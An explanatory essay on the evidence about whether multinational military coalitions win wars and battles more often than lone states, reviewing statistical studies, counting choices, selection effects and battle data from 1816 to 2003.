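# How well coalitions fight: evidence on multinational coalitions and lone states in war

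## What counts as a coalition, a victory and a fair comparison

A military coalition is a group of states that fight on the same side of a war and coordinate what their forces do. Coalitions fought both world wars and many small wars. According to Wolford's *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, 40% of the wars between states in the past two centuries involved more than two states. Soldiers and scholars have long disagreed about how well coalitions fight. Partners together have more troops, money and industry than any one of them has alone, but their governments have separate aims and must agree before their forces act.

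Pessimists about coalitions like to quote Maurice Sarrail, the French general who led a multinational Allied army at Salonika in Greece during the First World War. He supposedly said that since seeing alliances at work "I have lost something of my admiration for Napoleon". The English wording comes from Morey (2018), *Successful Military Coalitions*, a statistical study of why some coalitions win and others lose. The historian Neiberg (2021), in *Coalition Warfare*, tells the same story about Ferdinand Foch, the French marshal who coordinated the Allied armies in France in 1918, but adds "or so the story goes" and notes that the remark was credited to Sarrail first. The attribution is shaky, but the point is the same whoever said it. Napoleon built his reputation by beating coalitions, and Neiberg explains that he could exploit their internal disagreements, so a general who has seen those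 disagreements first-hand finds his victories less impressive.

Checking the joke against the historical record requires decisions about definitions and counting, and those decisions can change the answer.

### Allies, partners and states that merely share an enemy

Research on war distinguishes between "alliance" and "coalition", although the words mean much the same thing in ordinary speech. An alliance is a written agreement between states, made before a war, that promises aid, neutrality or consultation. NATO is the familiar example. An alliance need not include a promise to fight, so two states that sign a neutrality pact are allies in this sense.

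A coalition is a group of states that coordinate their military activity on the same side of a war, whether or not they were allies before it. The states that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 are an example. Morey counts states as a coalition if they agreed on a joint military plan, even if each then ran its own army. Talks that never produced such a plan do not qualify.

Many states have shared an enemy without meeting that standard for a coalition. In 1849 several Catholic states sent troops against the Roman Republic to return Rome to the Pope, but they competed over which of them would do it. Morey classes this as a war in parallel, in which several states fight the same enemy without a joint plan. From his reading of the histories, he puts the Prussian and Italian campaigns against Austria in the summer of 1866 in the same class, even though Prussia and Italy had signed a treaty of alliance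 that spring.

A battlefield coalition is narrower and consists of forces from two or more political communities that fight the same battle side by side. The contingents of the United Nations Command in Korea often fought this way. The Soviet Union and the Western Allies did not form a battlefield coalition in the Second World War, because Soviet forces fought no meaningful battles alongside American and British troops (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer 2022, *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions*). The term is broader in one respect, since the members need not be states. About 40% of the battlefield coalitions that Cappella Zielinski and Grauer identified between 1900 and 2003 included at least one non-state force. One example is the Cuban army's partnership in 1975 with the MPLA, a movement then fighting for control of Angola.

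The distinction between alliances and coalitions matters quite a lot, judging by the battle data. Fewer than 40% of the battlefield coalitions that Cappella Zielinski and Grauer counted included two members that had already agreed in writing to defend each other. A researcher who used defence treaties to find battlefield coalitions would miss most of them and would include some treaties that nobody honoured. Evidence about whether alliances deter attack, or whether allies keep their word, is therefore poor evidence about how coalitions fight.

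### The list of wars and the record of results

Most of the statistical work starts from the Correlates of War project's list of wars between states since 1816, which includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The Napoleonic Wars, which Sarrail's joke refers to, ended in 1815, so they are not in the data.

The list names the participants and the winner of each war, but it does not identify the coalitions. Morey found no existing data on that, so he looked for signs of a joint plan in histories and memoirs of every war with several states on one side. The evidence was mostly clear, but he found very little either way for two Central American wars and recorded no coalition in them.

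Large wars are also hard to classify, because allies may not fight together on every front. Germany, Italy and Japan were all Axis powers, but Germany and Japan never integrated their operations and sometimes worked against each other's interests. In the First World War, Germany fought alone on the Western Front and with Austria-Hungary on the Eastern. Morey therefore follows earlier researchers in splitting both world wars and the Vietnam War into several conflicts, and he splits the Korean War himself. Before China intervened, North Korea fought alone against an American-led coalition, and Morey counts this phase as a coalition victory. Afterwards, two coalitions fought to a draw. Counted as one conflict, the war would be a single draw between coalitions, so splitting it adds one coalition victory over a lone state, meaning a state that fights without partners. Either choice is defensible,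 but his dataset has only 94 conflicts, with 188 warring sides, so a handful of such choices can shift a percentage.

There are two common ways to score the result of a war. One gives a side 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. The other gives 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Morey runs his analysis both ways. Under the first method, half of all sides would win if every war had a winner, but draws bring the average win rate below half.

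Neither score shows what each member of the winning side gained, and one member may have good reason to feel cheated. France and Piedmont fought Austria together in 1859, but France, fearing a strong Italy as a neighbour, stopped the war before Piedmont had achieved all its goals.

### Measuring power

A coalition that beats a much weaker enemy has not necessarily fought well, so researchers need to measure each side's strength. The usual measure is the Composite Indicator of National Capabilities, or CINC score, which also comes from the Correlates of War project. It is a state's average share of the world total across six items: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A score of 0.08 means that the state's shares average 8%. For a coalition, Morey adds up the members' scores from the last year before the war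 and divides the sum by the score of the other side.

Adding up members' CINC scores can overstate a coalition's strength, because the scores include steel production and soldiers that members may never commit to the war. Suppose states A, B and C, with scores of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, fight state D, which has 0.08. The coalition's total is 0.10, which gives it an advantage of 1.25 to 1. But if A commits everything, B commits half of what it has, and C declares war but sends nothing, the coalition's effective total is 0.075. The ratio falls to about 0.94, making D the stronger side.

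Adding the scores assumes that forces combine perfectly and that every member contributes all it has. Morey concedes that both assumptions are questionable but argues that any discount would be arbitrary. That seems right, and a discount would also build an assumption about coalitions' efficiency into the data used to study it. A lone state's score can also overstate the forces it is able to use. Spain, in its nineteenth-century war on the Pacific coast of South America, was thousands of miles from home and could use only part of its military, yet its score covers all of it. But only in a coalition may a member hold its forces back because it expects its partners to do the work. If coalitions gain little from a higher summed score, their members may have sent too little or used what they sent badly, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

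### Counting one war three ways

If A, B and C win their war against D, that may count as one coalition victory or several, depending on what each row of the dataset stands for.

| Each row is | Rows from this war | Coalition victories in the data |
|---|---|---|
| a side | 2 (A, B and C together; D) | 1 |
| a participant | 4 (A; B; C; D) | 3 |
| a pair of opponents | 3 (A against D; B against D; C against D) | 3 |

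Counting by participant or by pair turns one victory by a coalition of three into three victories, and one by a coalition of ten into ten. It multiplies defeats in the same way, so the errors cancel only if winning and losing coalitions are the same size. In a second invented war, state E beats F and G without any help. Counted by side, coalitions have now won one war out of two. Counted by participant or by pair, they have three wins and two losses, a success rate of 60%, because the larger coalition carries more weight.

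Using pairs also distorts relative power, a point Morey takes from earlier work by the political scientist Paul Poast. Each row compares one coalition member's power with the enemy's. In the invented war, A is 0.75 times as strong as D, B about 0.38 times and C about 0.13 times. The dataset would then contain three cases of a weaker state defeating a stronger one, even though the coalition's combined strength was greater than D's.

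For these reasons Morey counts by side. The two rows from a war are still not independent, since one side's victory is the other's defeat, so he links them when he calculates his margins of error. Counting by participant is a poor way to find out how often coalitions win, but it is useful for studying how often a government that joins a coalition ends up among the winners, or when it deserts its partners. Each government made its own decision, so each should have its own row.

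### Winning often, causing the win and fighting efficiently

"Are coalitions any good at war?" runs together three separate questions:

- Do coalitions win more often than lone states?
- Does joining a coalition cause the win, so that the same state would have done worse against the same enemy alone?
- Does a coalition fight as well as one state with the same total resources?

A coalition can win because of its partners and still be very inefficient. Suppose a coalition has a combined score of 0.20, its strongest member has 0.07, and the enemy has 0.08. If the coalition loses 40% of its strength to quarrels and half-hearted contributions, it still has 0.12, which is more than the enemy has. If the stronger side wins, the coalition wins, and it does so because of the partners, since its strongest member alone would have been weaker than the enemy. Sarrail's joke is about efficiency, so it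 isn't refuted by the fact that coalitions finally beat Napoleon in 1814 and again in 1815.

Finding out how often coalitions win takes only a careful count. Their efficiency is much harder to study, because the proper comparison is with a single state that has the same resources, and such a state seldom exists. No single country in 1943 had the combined resources of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, so we can compare their performance only with an estimate of how such a country would have fought.

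Selection effects make the causal question hard to answer. States choose which wars and coalitions to join, so the wars they fight with partners may differ from the start from the wars they fight alone, which would distort a comparison. Ideally, we would compare the same state fighting the same enemy twice, once with partners and once without, but no such pairs of wars exist.

Some of these differences make coalitions look better at fighting than they are. A state that starts a war can pick its target and the time and place of the fighting, and a group of states may attack a victim that any one of them could have beaten. Governments also like to join the side that is already winning. Italy declared war on France in June 1940, when the German army was days from Paris. In a case like that, the partnership formed because victory was likely, but a simple comparison of win rates would treat the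 partnership as the cause of the victory.

Other differences make coalitions look worse than they are. Wolford treats military cooperation as an exchange in which partners want something for their help, perhaps money, a share of the spoils or a say in strategy. A state that wants a coalition weighs these demands against the military benefit. A government that is confident of winning alone has little reason to make such concessions. One would expect it to seek partners when the enemy is formidable, so coalitions would fight more than their share of hard wars.

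A list of wars leaves out coalitions whose target gave in without a fight. Wolford includes them because he counts a coalition from the moment that states jointly threaten force in a crisis. If the weakest targets are the most likely to give in, the targets that coalitions actually fight are tougher than average. But in Wolford's data, crises with a coalition escalate more often than crises in which states act alone, and they also draw in additional states more often. The coalitions' greater power does not fully account for either difference, which is why he denies that they are "mere aggregations of power". A coalition may therefore face more enemies partly because it is a coalition.

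Researchers try to correct for these problems with statistical controls, which compare sides that are alike in other respects. Morey controls for which side started the war, the ratio of CINC scores, the number of democracies on a side and the number of states. These controls help when several strong states attack a weak one. They help much less with Italy in 1940, because controls can only adjust for what has been measured, and no dataset records how sure a government was of victory when it joined. The biases also run in opposite directions and nobody knows their sizes, so a raw gap in win rates could overstate or understate what partners contribute.

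## Whole wars since 1816: how often coalitions win

Most wars begin with two states and never draw in a third. Gartner and Siverson (1996), in *War Expansion and War Outcome*, attributed this to how attackers choose their targets. A government planning a war picks a state that it believes will get no outside help and that it can beat if none comes. If so, attackers should win most often when the war stays one against one, as planned, and least often when the target receives any help. Gartner and Siverson found this pattern in wars from 1816 to 1975 using probit regression, which estimates how different factors change the probability of an outcome, and concluded that attackers act as predators.

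Partners may rescue victims, but this finding doesn't prove it. A government that was wrong about who would help its victim may also have been wrong about the victim's army, in which case it would have struggled even if nobody had helped. The finding also covers only partners of the side under attack, and many coalitions are attackers.

### Coalitions against everyone else

Morey (2016), in *Military Coalitions and the Outcome of Interstate Wars*, compared coalitions of every kind with states that fought outside one, in what he presents as the first general study of how effective coalitions are in wars between states. He argued that the benefits of cooperation outweigh its many drawbacks, and he found that coalitions had greater odds of victory in the wars of 1816 to 2007. The result held after he corrected for selection bias and for endogeneity, which arises when the expected result of a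 war influences who forms a coalition to fight it. These corrections depend on assumptions about why coalitions form, so they make it more credible that fighting in a coalition raises the odds of victory, but they don't prove it.

The simplest model in Morey's 2018 study, which has no controls, implies that sides without a coalition won about 42% of the time, while coalitions won 52% to 71% of the time, depending on how far the members centralised their command. Across the 30 coalitions on his list, that comes to roughly two wins in three. In *A century of coalitions in battle* (2022), Cappella Zielinski and Grauer also found that coalitions had an advantage in individual battles.

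The data include only thirty coalitions, and the gap between their win rate and that of lone states rests on fewer than thirty wars. Lone states' easy wins over isolated victims don't raise the average for lone states, because the victim is a lone state too. Unless it ends in a draw, each such war adds one win and one loss to the same record. A war between two coalitions does the same to the coalitions' record, and Morey's data contain only two of those: the fighting in North Africa and the Mediterranean in the Second World War, and Korea after China's entry. The gap therefore comes from wars between a coalition and a side without one. By a rough calculation, reversing the results of five of these wars would shrink the gap from more than 20 percentage points to a few points.

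*Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, a study of what happens to coalitions after they win, starts from 26 war-winning coalitions since 1815. These victories alone can't give a win rate, which also requires a count of the coalitions that lost. In 12 of the 26 coalitions, at least two members later went to war against each other, which is a reason for caution about the value of winning.

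### What three more partners are worth

In *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, Graham, Gartzke and Fariss (2015) argue that democracies tend to win their wars because they bring more and stronger coalition partners. To test this, they examine how a state's chance of victory changes with the number of its partners.

They used two samples covering 1816 to 2000, one of wars and one of militarised disputes, which are confrontations between states that range from a show of force to a full war. Each participant has its own row, which gives about 340 rows for wars and more than 4,000 for disputes. They used ordered probit, a method for results that come in a natural order, here defeat, draw and victory. The model gives each participant a score based on its number of partners, its own CINC score, its opponents' CINC scores, its type of government, the quality of its troops and how prone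 the two opponents are to disputes. A higher score means that victory is more likely and defeat less likely.

In wars, three more partners are associated with an 11% higher probability of victory and a 10% lower probability of defeat. These look like relative changes, not percentage points. In one version of the model in the *Appendix* by Graham, Gartzke and Fariss, the coefficient is about 0.04 per partner, so three partners add about 0.13 to a state's score. That would raise a 45% chance of victory to 50%, a fairly modest gain of five percentage points, or 11% in relative terms.

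The estimate also depends heavily on big coalitions. Graham and colleagues list 32 members of the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991. If each of them has a row, that war supplies 32 victories by states with 31 partners, almost a tenth of all the rows for wars. Graham and colleagues link those rows when they calculate the margins of error, but a very large coalition can still pull the estimate towards its own result.

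Who counts as a partner also matters. Graham and colleagues list 21 partners for the United States in Korea, many of which sent few troops, whereas Morey counts 14 states with troops in that coalition after China's entry. One remedy is to use the logarithm of the number of partners, so that a second or third partner counts for much more than a thirtieth. When they do this, the effect in wars stays positive but narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The effect in disputes remains clear.

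Counting by participant probably also explains a disagreement about attackers. In Morey's data, the side that starts a war is more likely to win it, but in the data Graham and colleagues use, a state that starts a conflict is less likely to win. Both can be true of wars like the one that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which has one losing attacker and either one winner, if counted by side, or as many as 32, if counted by participant. The disagreement matters here because controlling for who started the war also weakens the partner effect. In wars, the effect drops from about 0.04 to between 0.03 and 0.036 per partner and is no longer significant at the 5% level.

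Luck is a less worrying explanation. For each version of the model, Graham and colleagues shuffled the partner counts at random among the participants 1,000 times. The real estimate fell outside the range of the shuffled estimates in every version. But the test is easier to pass than it should be, because members of a coalition have almost the same partner count and the same result, and shuffling the counts individually breaks up that clustering. Adding coalition size also improved the model's predictions for cases held back from the estimation.

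Their claim that the effect varies little from period to period is less convincing. It holds for disputes, but in wars the estimate is about 0.07 per partner before 1946 and only about 0.01 from then until the end of the Cold War. The margins of error are too wide to show whether the effect really fell.

### Do democracies have more friends or better ones?

Graham and colleagues explain why democracies would attract more partners, as the bar fight theory holds, by pointing to what democracies fight for. Victors who want land must divide it, so each extra partner leaves less for the others, whereas every partner can fully enjoy the defeat of an aggressor. If democracies more often fight for aims that partners can share in this way, they can more easily accept bigger coalitions.

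In the Korean War, one of their two examples, 16 of the 22 states on the American-led side were democracies by their count, and most of those came from far away and had no claim to Korean territory. When South Korea pushed late in the war to fight on for more land, none of its partners would support it. In the Gulf War, their other example, the 31 coalition members with data averaged 6.29 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). The 22 of them from outside the region averaged 9.29.

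Two American-led coalitions are little evidence for a theory about two centuries, but there is also statistical evidence. In one version of the model in the *Appendix*, a democracy at war has roughly twice as many partners as a non-democracy of the same strength facing equally strong opponents. The association between democracy and number of partners is strongest in recent decades. For wars before 1946, it is close to zero using the Polity scale of democracy and weak using a simple division into democracies and non-democracies.

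Graham and colleagues estimate two equations together, one for whether a state has partners and one for whether it wins. If democracies win because of their coalitions, democracy should predict having partners, having partners should predict victory, and democracy should have little separate effect on winning. They find this pattern in most versions of the model. In one set of estimates for wars, the direct effect of a state's Polity score on its chance of victory is practically zero. They conclude that coalition size accounts for most of the democratic advantage, and in some versions for all of it.

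The exceptions deserve more weight than they get. Graham and colleagues describe one model as the only one of 24 in which type of government clearly outweighs coalition size. But they also rerun the analysis on a revised list of wars by Reiter, Stam and Horowitz, who broke up large wars and reconsidered disputed cases. In two of the joint models on that list, the number of partners has no detectable effect on victory, while democracy still has a strong one. When Graham and colleagues replace the number of partners with the partners' combined CINC scores, coalitions matter again. These results fit a theory in which strong partners help win wars, but not one in which having many partners is enough.

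Ajin Choi, a political scientist, had offered a different explanation in 2004. In her view democracies make better partners, so the quality of a coalition matters and not just its size. Graham and colleagues raise several objections. If democratic partners were more reliable, a state with such partners would need fewer of them, yet democracies fight in larger coalitions. Choi's own results show no sign that democracies benefit more than other states from having democratic partners. And if everyone wanted democratic partners, autocracies should seek them out too. To check this last point they turn to peacetime alliances and calculate how often a pair of states has one in a given year:

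| Pair | Chance of an alliance in a given year |
|---|---|
| Two democracies | 9.40% |
| A democracy and an autocracy | 3.00% |
| Two autocracies | 7.73% |

States evidently ally with governments like their own, which counts against the idea that all states prefer democracies as allies. But this pattern supports a simpler version of Choi's argument. In the table, a democracy is three times as likely to be allied with another democracy as with an autocracy, so if democracies are better partners, other democracies are more likely to have them. The lack of an extra benefit for democracies is compatible with this argument, because it would only mean that a good partner is equally useful to every state. Peacetime alliances are, in any case, a poor guide to which states fight together.

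Morey's 2018 results suggest that democracies make better coalition partners than other states. His model has separate terms for the number of states on a side and the number of democracies among them. For a given balance of power and command structure, one more non-democracy lowers the odds of victory by about 37%, while one more democracy raises them by about 38% when both terms are combined. He suggests that a small coalition of democracies may do better than a larger one that includes other states. The margins of error are wide, and the model doesn't show why democratic partners do better. They may be more reliable, or they may have joined wars their side was already more likely to win.

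These data seem unlikely to settle the argument. The Korean and Gulf coalitions were both large and mostly democratic, so it is hard to separate the effect of the number of partners from the effect of their quality. Choi's explanation and the bar fight theory may well both be true.

### Joining the side that is already winning

Democracies may also win because of when they join wars. *Reassessing the democratic advantage in interstate wars using k-adic datasets* re-examines earlier studies of democracy and victory, many of which had split multilateral wars into pairs of opponents. Several of the earlier results changed with "k-adic" data, which keep such wars whole. Most importantly, the link between democracy and victory appears strongest among states that enter a war after it has begun.

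A state that enters late may choose the likely winner, as Italy did in June 1940, or it may turn a doubtful war into a victory. A record of who joined and who won is not enough to tell which happened. The finding is still a problem for the bar fight theory, because if democracies are good at spotting winners, they will tend to end up in large, successful coalitions without having caused their success.

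Latecomers make up about half of all participants in wars, though only 15% in the broader sample of disputes. Because latecomers may pick the side that is likely to win, Graham and colleagues analyzed them separately from the states that were there from the start. In wars, the effect for original participants is about 0.09 per partner, while for latecomers it is 0.03 to 0.04 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Latecomers picking winners therefore can't explain the whole association between partners and victory. When partners are measured by combined CINC scores instead, the effect is clear among latecomers. Among original participants, it is clear with one measure of democracy and very uncertain with the other.

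This answers the objection that latecomers' own rows produce the result, but latecomers can still affect the rows of original participants. Germany was an original participant in the war against France, and Italy became its partner because Germany was winning. Dropping Italy's row does not remove Italy from Germany's list of partners. Fixing this would require recounting each state's partners as of the start of the war, which Graham and colleagues do not mention doing. An original participant's success can therefore still be credited to its partners when they joined because it was already winning.

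Their joint models show a hint of bias in the other direction. These models allow for unmeasured influences on both whether a state has partners and whether it wins. If states mostly joined likely winners, those influences should make both more likely. But in most of the models for wars, the influences that make a state more likely to have partners are estimated to make it less likely to win. That would fit states that seek help against dangerous enemies, in which case a simple comparison understates what partners contribute.

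The hint is weak because in many of the models the estimate could easily be zero. Also, to separate the effect of partners from the reasons for having them, a researcher would ideally use a factor that changes how many partners a state gets but doesn't otherwise influence the war. Distance from potential allies might be an imperfect candidate. In the joint models, every influence on having partners is also included as an influence on victory, so the separation depends on assumptions about the statistical distribution of the unmeasured influences, which reasonable people may not trust much.

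### Added strength and wasted strength

Even if partners cause victories, coalitions may fight inefficiently. In the models that count partners, Graham and colleagues hold constant a state's own power and its opponents' power, but not its partners' power. The estimated effect of each added partner therefore includes that partner's soldiers and factories. A positive effect means only that this extra strength outweighs whatever the coalition wastes.

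Morey's model comes closer to testing efficiency because it controls for the balance of power. With relative strength held constant, the estimated effect of an extra state is negative. The two studies test different things, which explains their apparent disagreement about whether more partners help. A partner's army can make it worth having even if fitting it into the coalition reduces efficiency. The negative estimate is uncertain, though, because the model's measure of power does not predict victory at the 5% level. If power is poorly controlled for, the estimated effect of the number of states may partly reflect other differences between large and small coalitions.

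The estimates in the *Appendix* also allow a rough check on whether coalitions waste power, because some models include both a state's own CINC score and the combined score of its partners. If coalitions wasted nothing, a given amount of power should raise the chance of victory equally whether it belonged to the state or to its partners. On the revised list of wars, the two effects are almost identical, 3.18 for a state's own power and 3.17 for its partners'. In one of the joint models on the original list, they are 5.23 and 1.18, which would make partners' power worth less than a quarter of the state's own. In disputes, partners' power sometimes appears to be worth more than the state's own.

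These figures could reflect either nearly perfect cooperation or great waste, partly because whole-war data record what partners possessed, not what they sent. *The effective power of military coalitions* addresses this by estimating each state's effort. It assumes that free riding and competition between partners make a coalition's power differ from the sum of its members' power.

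## Battles from 1900 to 2003: where the coalition advantage comes from

Thirty coalitions are too few to show which kinds of partnership win. Single battles offer many more cases. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer's dataset, Belligerents in Battle, covers 492 major land battles in 62 wars between states from 1900 to 2003. Each side of a battle has its own row, which makes 984 rows. Of these, 228 are for battlefield coalitions and 756 are for lone belligerents, meaning states or non-state forces that fought the battle without partners.

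### Coding a battle

The wars come from the Correlates of War list. Battles are harder to list than wars, and earlier collections had gaps. Todd Lehmann and Yuri Zhukov's dataset, for example, relies on a single reference work and omits several wars, including the Franco-Thai War of 1940–1941 and the Kargil War of 1999.

Belligerents in Battle gives the place of each battle and each side's participants, troops and casualties. Some entries depend on a judgement, such as whether to count a colonial force separately. A colonial army under imperial command counts as part of the empire's forces, so a British army with Indian divisions would normally be one belligerent. It would be a coalition if the Indian divisions had their own independent command in the field.

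Troop numbers are often estimates. Where a source lists only units, the two researchers assume that each unit was at maximum strength. They acknowledge that these totals are too high, because units rarely go into battle at full strength. Casualty rates, which are losses as a share of troops, are therefore too low. This has little effect on comparisons between coalitions and lone belligerents as long as the error is about the same for both. The totals also leave out air and naval forces, whose numbers in a given battle are hard to establish.

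Studying battles has advantages over studying whole wars. A war has one result, but a state may fight some of its battles alone and others beside partners, and only battle data can separate the two. Unlike CINC scores, the troop totals count only the soldiers who were present. Researchers can also use the order of battles to check whether two armies had fought together before.

The drawback of comparing battles is that a belligerent that fought alone may have had many allies elsewhere. The Soviet army fought alone when it stopped the Germans at Kursk in July 1943, although the United States was sending it supplies and the Western Allies landed in Sicily during the battle. The comparison therefore measures the value of fighting side by side, while help from distant allies improves the record of lone belligerents.

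### A gap of nine points

Cappella Zielinski and Grauer report that coalitions won almost 54% of their battles, while lone belligerents won 45%. About one battle in twenty had no winner.

How likely is it that a gap of nine percentage points is due to luck? If all the rows were independent, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, would be

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 228 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 756) ≈ 0.038,

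or 3.8 points. The gap is about 2.4 times as large, which clears the usual threshold of 1.96.

But, as with whole wars, the two rows from each battle are linked, and battles in the same war tend to have similar results. Germany won a string of battles in 1940 with the same army, the same methods and often the same opponents. A standard correction for such clusters multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of battles in each war and ρ is the correlation between their results. The dataset averages about eight battles per war. With a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error grows by 30%, and the gap is then about 1.8 standard errors, below the threshold.

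This correction applies in full only if a side fights the whole war either with partners or alone. Many sides do some of both, so 1.8 isn't necessarily a better figure than 2.4. But the world wars contain far more than eight battles each, which makes the problem worse. It seems fair to call the overall gap suggestive.

The gap also rests on fewer than 492 battles because, as with whole wars, only contests between a coalition and a lone belligerent contribute to it. *Organizing for performance* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer 2020), a study of how coalitions organise themselves, used an earlier version of the data in which 178 of 480 battles involved at least one coalition. If the share is similar in the later version, about 180 battles had a coalition and some 45 of those had one on each side, which leaves roughly 135 between a coalition and a lone belligerent. Reversing 16 coalition victories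 among those 135 would close the gap.

Recent American campaigns do not seem to explain the coalition advantage, although coalitions made up more than half of the sides in major battles after the Cold War, compared with nearly a quarter over the whole period. The averages stay much the same without the post-Cold War battles, but some of the differences between coalitions and lone belligerents are no longer statistically significant.

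### Without the Americans

The United States matters a great deal to the results for the whole period. American forces took part in about 34% of the battlefield coalitions (some 78). When the two researchers drop every battle that involved the United States, the remaining coalitions win less often than lone belligerents, but the difference is not statistically significant. The differences in manpower and casualties slightly favour the coalitions, but they are not significant either.

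A rough calculation shows how well the American coalitions must have done. If the other 66% won no more than 45% of their battles, the American ones need a win rate of at least

(54 − 0.66 × 45) / 0.34 ≈ 71%

to bring the average up to 54%. This is only approximate, because dropping America's battles also removes its opponents and the battles it fought alone, so the comparison group changes too.

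Troop numbers are part of the explanation. Coalitions with American forces had on average 58.3% of the troops in their battles, an advantage of about 1.4 to 1, while coalitions without them had 50.5%. The true American advantage was probably larger, because the troop totals leave out aircraft and warships, and few of America's opponents could match it in either.

The battle figures don't show how the United States would have done by itself, so they alone can't establish that American coalitions win because of the United States and that its partners hardly matter. A better test is to compare American operations that had partners with those that did not. RAND's *Building Military Coalitions*, a study of American military interventions since 1946, comes close to making this comparison. It found that coalitions can help the United States achieve its objectives, but that there is "no clear trend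 in the data".

That result is consistent with the sceptical reading but does not prove it. RAND looked at political objectives, which an army can fail to achieve even if it wins all its battles. It also found that the United States is more likely to use a coalition when it expects the operation to be demanding. If coalitions take on the harder operations, an equal success rate would mean that the partners helped.

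### Treaties and the partners that cannot sign them

Pre-war defence treaties appear to matter about as much as American participation. Coalitions in which no two members had such a treaty won 46.9% of their battles, compared with 45.3% for lone belligerents, a difference well within the range of chance. These ad hoc coalitions also had slightly more troops and lower casualties than lone belligerents, but neither difference was significant.

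The only clear difference was that ad hoc coalitions fought on their home territory more often, 55.9% of the time compared with 40.9% for lone belligerents, possibly because foreign armies often come to the aid of an invaded country. If so, many ad hoc coalitions were in trouble before they formed, and their win rate would understate what the partners contributed.

The win rate of coalitions with a treaty follows from the other figures. Since such coalitions make up just under 40% of those that Cappella Zielinski and Grauer counted, their win rate must have been about

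(54 − 0.6 × 46.9) / 0.4 ≈ 65%.

A share of 35% gives 67%, so the exact share makes little difference. The result puts treaty-bound coalitions about 18 points ahead of ad hoc ones, which agrees with the researchers' description of them as particularly powerful. Their average casualty rate was only slightly lower, at 19.6% compared with 21.8%.

Before crediting the treaties with those 18 points, one should look at who was in the ad hoc coalitions. Defence treaties of this kind are agreements between states, so a partnership between a state and a rebel movement cannot have one. Coalitions with non-state members lost most of their battles. They were also far more common in some groups than in others:

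| Members of the coalition | Coalitions | With a non-state member |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies only | 45 | 0 |
| Democracies and others | 63 | 11 (17.5%) |
| No democracies | 120 | 79 (65.8%) |

Of the 228 coalitions, 90 had a non-state member, which could account for much of the apparent effect of treaties. At least 137 coalitions had no treaty, and at 46.9% they won about 64 battles. Suppose that these included all 90 coalitions with non-state members, and that those 90 won 40% of the time (a rate invented for illustration), or 36 battles. The other 47 coalitions without treaties, made up entirely of states, would then have won 28 battles, or 60%. That is close to the 65% for coalitions with treaties, so most of the apparent effect of treaties would be the effect of having no rebels or militias on one's side.

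If coalitions with non-state members won 45% of their battles instead, the estimated win rate for all-state ad hoc coalitions would fall to about 50%, and treaties would look valuable again. The overlap between ad hoc coalitions and those with non-state members also cannot have been complete, because two allied states may bring a local militia into battle with them. Settling the question requires comparing treaty-bound and ad hoc coalitions made up only of states.

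The table's results for democracy have the same problem. Coalitions of democracies did very well, but none had a non-state member, while two-thirds of the coalitions without any democracy had one. Some of the apparent democratic advantage may come from having regular armies as partners.

Coalitions with non-state members do badly, possibly because militias are poorly equipped or hard to coordinate with. States may also turn to militias mainly when no better partner is available, in which case these coalitions would have struggled anyway.

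### Fighting together a second time

Having fought together before seems to make a large difference. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer found that coalitions with this experience won nearly 60% of their battles and those without it won 40%, a difference significant at the 1% level. Because the two rates average out at 54%, at least 70% of the coalitions must have had this experience, so the 40% figure is probably based on between 50 and 70 coalitions.

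A coalition counts as experienced if at least two of its members have fought a major battle together, either earlier in the current war or in another war between states in the past 25 years. This standard is easy to meet. Britain and France met it in 1914 because both had sent troops against the Boxer Rebellion in China 14 years earlier, yet they quarrelled over command before the Marne and cooperated better at Ypres only after learning from that battle. They would meet it again in May 1940, 22 years after the First World War ended, when Germany defeated them within weeks.

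Larger coalitions also count as experienced more easily, because a single experienced pair of members is enough. Two members form one pair, three form three, and ten form 45. The treaty measure works the same way. Coalitions with American forces averaged 3.2 members and the others 2.3, so both measures may partly reflect coalition size and American participation.

Even so, experienced coalitions did better whether or not they outnumbered their enemy. Among coalitions that outnumbered their enemy, the experienced ones won about 45% more of their battles than the inexperienced ones. Experience raised the chance of victory by more than 50% among outnumbered coalitions, and by 60% among coalitions with a defence treaty. These are relative increases, so a rise from 40% to 60% would be an increase of 50%. Experienced coalitions that won while outnumbered include the Americans and British at Salerno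 in 1943 and the Cubans and the MPLA in several battles in Angola in 1975.

These subgroup results are the best evidence that practice itself helps, because they compare coalitions that are alike in at least one important respect. But they don't account for timing. Unless its members had fought together in an earlier war, a coalition counts as inexperienced in its first battle and experienced from the second onwards, so the comparison is partly between early and later battles. A coalition may do better later because its factories have started to deliver tanks. Partners that suffer a disaster in their first battle may also never fight a second, which removes some of the worst coalitions from the experienced group.

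The world wars were unusually bloody, and they lasted long enough for partners to fight together many times. In those wars, 85.0% of coalitions had experience, compared with 69.6% in all other wars, and coalitions suffered an average casualty rate of 27.0%, compared with 17.6%. A raw comparison that includes the world wars can therefore wrongly suggest that experience increases casualties.

Experience made no difference to the odds of success in two types of coalition: those with American forces and those made up only of democracies. Both types won far more often than they lost, so there may have been little left for practice to improve. Peacetime exercises may also have taught these armies some of what others had to learn in battle. Still, the exceptions weaken the case that practice is the key to coalition warfare, since coalitions with American forces alone account for a third of the cases.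 RAND similarly found that in American interventions, past experience with partners brings some benefit but cannot overcome the main difficulties of fighting as a coalition.

### Good partnerships or good partners?

Treaties and practice could plausibly cause victories, because allies can work out command and supply in peacetime, and armies that have fought together know what to expect from each other. But governments don't choose their treaty partners at random, and they are unlikely to keep fighting beside an army they consider useless. RAND found that states with close ties to the United States are more likely to join its coalitions. Armies that fight together may therefore have been strong and compatible all along, and the treaty or earlier battle would be a sign of that.

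An early analysis of the battle data shows how much the choice of partners can matter. Cappella Zielinski, Grauer and Poast (2018), in *Better Together Or Alone*, presented preliminary results from 130 battles in the two world wars. They separated democracies from other states and compared how often each won alone and in a coalition. The table gives the number of cases in brackets, and its last row combines the two groups:

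| | Won alone | Won in a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 65% (52) | 64% (28) |
| Non-democracies | 30% (154) | 50% (18) |
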